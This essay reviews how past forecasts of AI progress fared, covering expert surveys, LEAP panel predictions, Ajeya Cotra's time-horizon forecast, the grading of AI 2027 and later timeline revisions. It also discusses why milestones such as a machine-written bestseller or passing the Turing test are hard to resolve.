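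Narrower predictions are easier to check. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the 2,778 respondents to the 2023 survey collectively gave AI at least a 50% chance of being able to build a payment-processing website from scratch without help by 2028. They gave similar odds to an AI downloading and fine-tuning a language model by itself.

AI could probably build the website by late 2026, since METR's latest results suggest that the best models can do programming tasks that take people about a week. It is less clear whether AI could do the fine-tuning. OpenAI's agents usually failed without help when researchers asked them to launch a training run, but those runs were part of a large company's research, and fine-tuning a small public model is simpler. The verdict also depends on how reliable the AI has to be, since the prediction might count as true if one success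 is enough but not yet if the AI has to succeed ten times out of ten.

The 2016 survey had 32 milestones of this kind. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared them with events after ChatGPT appeared and concluded that the experts had got the overall pace about right. It warned, however, that judging individual milestones was hard and subjective. *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports a similar survey from 2019, found that researchers expected one of the milestones, writing a *New York Times* bestseller, sooner than those surveyed in 2016 had.

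### Forecasts of test scores

The Forecasting Research Institute's LEAP panel collects predictions from AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several of the panel's forecasts along with his own, which he made after joining in August 2025. The table includes LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of contest programming problems, and FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics.

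| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LiveCodeBench Pro | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath | 32% (Todd) | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| 80% time horizon | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| Annualized revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

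Todd's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro was well above the panel's average, but models still scored more than twice what he predicted, a year early. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, while experts did better. The heads of AI companies were the main group that was too optimistic. Todd suggests that developments they expected in six months took between six and 18 months.

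The time-horizon result holds even if METR's estimate is rather inaccurate. Reasonable ways of fitting METR's curve give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about two. If the April figure was twice the true value, the models needed one more doubling to reach three hours. At about four months per doubling, they would have reached it in August, well before the end of the year.

Todd gives two reasons for his own misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he placed many forecasts halfway between that trend and the slower one before it. He also misread low scores. On an S-shaped curve like the one Epoch AI uses for its index, equal gains in ability multiply the odds of success by equal amounts. A rise from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, as does a rise from 10% to 20%, while a rise from 10% to 12% increases them by only about a quarter. So if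 progress continues at the same rate, someone who sees a score rise from 2% to 4% and expects another two points will guess too low.

Both benchmarks in the table consist of problems with answers that are easy to check, which is where models have improved fastest. By contrast, forecasters overestimated how much AI would help with ordinary work in METR's first trial with experienced developers. Economists predicted beforehand that AI would save a lot of time, but tasks took longer with it. Todd and most other forecasters also expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now, and he counts that as correct. His title fairly describes the forecasts about benchmarks and revenue, but not those about how much the models would change people's work.

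### A forecast that lasted a few weeks

In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of the year, with a 60% chance that it would fall between 15 and 40 hours. She started from Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon of five hours. At the long-run rate of slightly under two doublings a year, this would grow to a little under 20 hours, and she raised her estimate above that in case the trend had sped up.

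Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February. Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* that her forecast already looked much too conservative. She didn't take the 12 hours literally, but Opus 4.6 solved, at least some of the time, 14 of the suite's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours. Her new guess was over 100 hours.

The outcome may well fall between her two forecasts. METR's November results gave GPT-6 Astra a time horizon of about a working week, or roughly 40 hours, which is the top of her January range. OpenAI released the model in early September. If the horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months from then, it would be about 85 hours at the end of December. The comparison is loose because METR had changed its tasks and it is uncertain how long such long tasks take people.

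Cotra also had a reason to expect the trend to steepen. An hour of debugging is hard to divide between people because each step depends on the last, but a project that would take one person a year usually consists of many smaller jobs, some of which a team can do at the same time. A model that can reliably do two-week jobs might therefore be able to finish much longer projects by dividing them up. She doubted that this would fully work, because people benefit from understanding the whole project, and dividing six months of work cleanly enough might itself take two months.

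She gave a 10% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the end of 2026. Human researchers were still in control of the work at Anthropic in November, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* This doesn't count against her forecast, because an event with a 10% chance usually doesn't happen.

### Grading AI 2027

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027* in April 2025. It is a scenario, with many numerical predictions, of how AI might develop through 2027, when AI systems take over programming and then AI research. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) checks the predictions for 2025 and concludes that progress on the quantitative measures was about 65% as fast as predicted.

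The grade measures how fast events moved compared with the forecast. For example, the scenario predicted that the leading company would be worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication. OpenAI reached that value in October, after six months, so on a simple calculation progress was about a third as fast as predicted. The graders averaged the results by category because seven of the 15 individual predictions were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the grade. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%.

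Forecasts of programming scores were among the clearest misses. The scenario predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. In a separate survey, forecasters predicted 88% by the end of 2025, and the best score was 81%. However, a model that solved every problem except those with known faulty tests would score about 84%. Faulty tests may therefore explain some of the shortfall in the second forecast, but they don't explain the first, since 74.5% is well below 84%.

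The scenario also did badly on how much AI was speeding up software research, mainly because the graders had revised their estimate of the starting point. Suppose forecasters think AI makes research 1.3 times as fast and predict 1.5 by the end of the year. They later decide that the speedup was only 1.1 at the start and is now 1.3. It rose by as much as they predicted, but there seems to be no progress compared with the original forecast, which started at 1.3.

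Revenue was slightly ahead of the scenario in 2025, with OpenAI at about $20 billion a year against a prediction of $18 billion. A commenter on the blog Second Thoughts who worked on the grading points out that the published score for money doesn't show this, because it averages revenue with valuations, which were behind. For September 2026, the scenario predicted that the biggest AI company would have revenue of $38 billion a year, while Todd puts Anthropic's at around $65 billion.

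Time horizons, by contrast, fell behind the forecast in 2026. When the group graded its 2025 predictions, the 80% horizon was almost exactly on the central path of the scenario's forecasting model. That path was easy to match in its first year because it then rises sharply, reaching about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Estimates based on METR's chart put the best models from Google and OpenAI at six to nine hours this autumn, and Naam argues that even these estimates are far too high for real work. Opus 4.6 had an 80% horizon of a little over an hour in February, so reaching 120 hours by December would have required the horizon to double about every six weeks.

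Todd points out that *AI 2027* shows the course of events its writers thought most likely, and that their median dates were later. A forecaster can think 2027 is the single most likely year for a milestone and still have a later median date, because the milestone might take decades. The writers therefore expected some lag behind the scenario.

### The forecasters' revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project lengthened its timelines during 2025 and shortened them again in 2026. One milestone it tracks is the automated coder, an AI good enough that an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028.

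Kokotajlo moved his forecast earlier partly because of faster progress and partly because Opus 4.6 impressed him. He had thought an automated coder would need an 80% time horizon of three years, and he reduced that to one. At his estimate of four months per doubling, that reduction alone brings the date forward by about six months.

METR's report on Anthropic then led to a much larger revision. If Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate that this is five months ahead of *AI 2027*. Less than three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, they had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November at under 4%. They now expect an AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers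 to arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down.

Other forecasters had also expected less. Mowshowitz notes that AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of 1.15 to 1.3 times for this year. Greenblatt may still have been right, because METR's estimate is uncertain. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true overall speed-up were 1.3 times, and attributing 80% of the extra 0.3 to AI gives 1.24, which is within his range.

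The cause of the speed-up is also disputed. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it. He adds that some of Anthropic's gains came from catching up with competitors. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown* that METR's researchers disagreed on some points. Lifland and colleagues used several kinds of extrapolation, and most point to 2027. These aren't independent confirmations, because most rely on data from the same company. Mowshowitz, who found the report less surprising than most, puts the chance of such an AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%.

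### Deciding whether a prediction came true

The surveys' bestseller milestone is an imperfect measure of writing quality, because sales also depend on the author's name and the publisher's marketing. A celebrity's machine-written memoir might reach the *New York Times* list without being any good, and few people might buy a machine-written novel even if it were excellent. The prediction also doesn't specify how much a person may edit, so judges could disagree about whether to count a book if a novelist rewrote half of the model's draft.

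A machine-written bestseller could appear without anyone noticing, since fine-tuning can hide a model's writing from detectors. A publisher who used such a model would have good reason not to disclose it, because readers are biased against machine authors. The prediction therefore becomes harder to confirm as the writing becomes more human-like.

When the forecast "an AI will pass the Turing test" came true depends on the pass mark and the instructions given to the AI. If fooling 30% of judges is enough, the organisers of the Reading contest could claim success in 2014. If judges have to pick the machine over a real person at least half the time, GPT-4.5 passed in 2025 with a persona prompt and failed without one.

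A prediction that models will fix bugs "as well as a programmer" is hard to score because the result depends on how the fixes are judged. The best models now get nearly perfect scores on SWE-bench Verified's automatic tests, but the maintainers in METR's review judged older models' patches much more harshly than the tests did. The maintainers also rejected many human patches, so a forecast question that required them to accept every patch would set a standard that programmers don't meet either.

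Forecasters can avoid such disputes by letting a panel decide. LEAP asked its panel members to predict what share of the panel would later say that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and the average answer for 2030 was 23%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* at first presented this as the probability of the scenario, then corrected the wording after a critic objected. The expected share can be very different from the probability. If there is a 23% chance that everyone will choose "rapid" and a 77% chance that nobody will, the expected share is 23%. It is also 23% if the panel is certain to split 23 to 77, but then there is no chance that most members will think the scenario happened.

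The AI Futures Project defines an automated coder by whether a company would rather lose its engineers than its AI, not by whether the code looks human or who wrote it. This definition is closer to what matters economically, but a company can keep both its engineers and its AI, so forecasters would have to guess when its preference changed.
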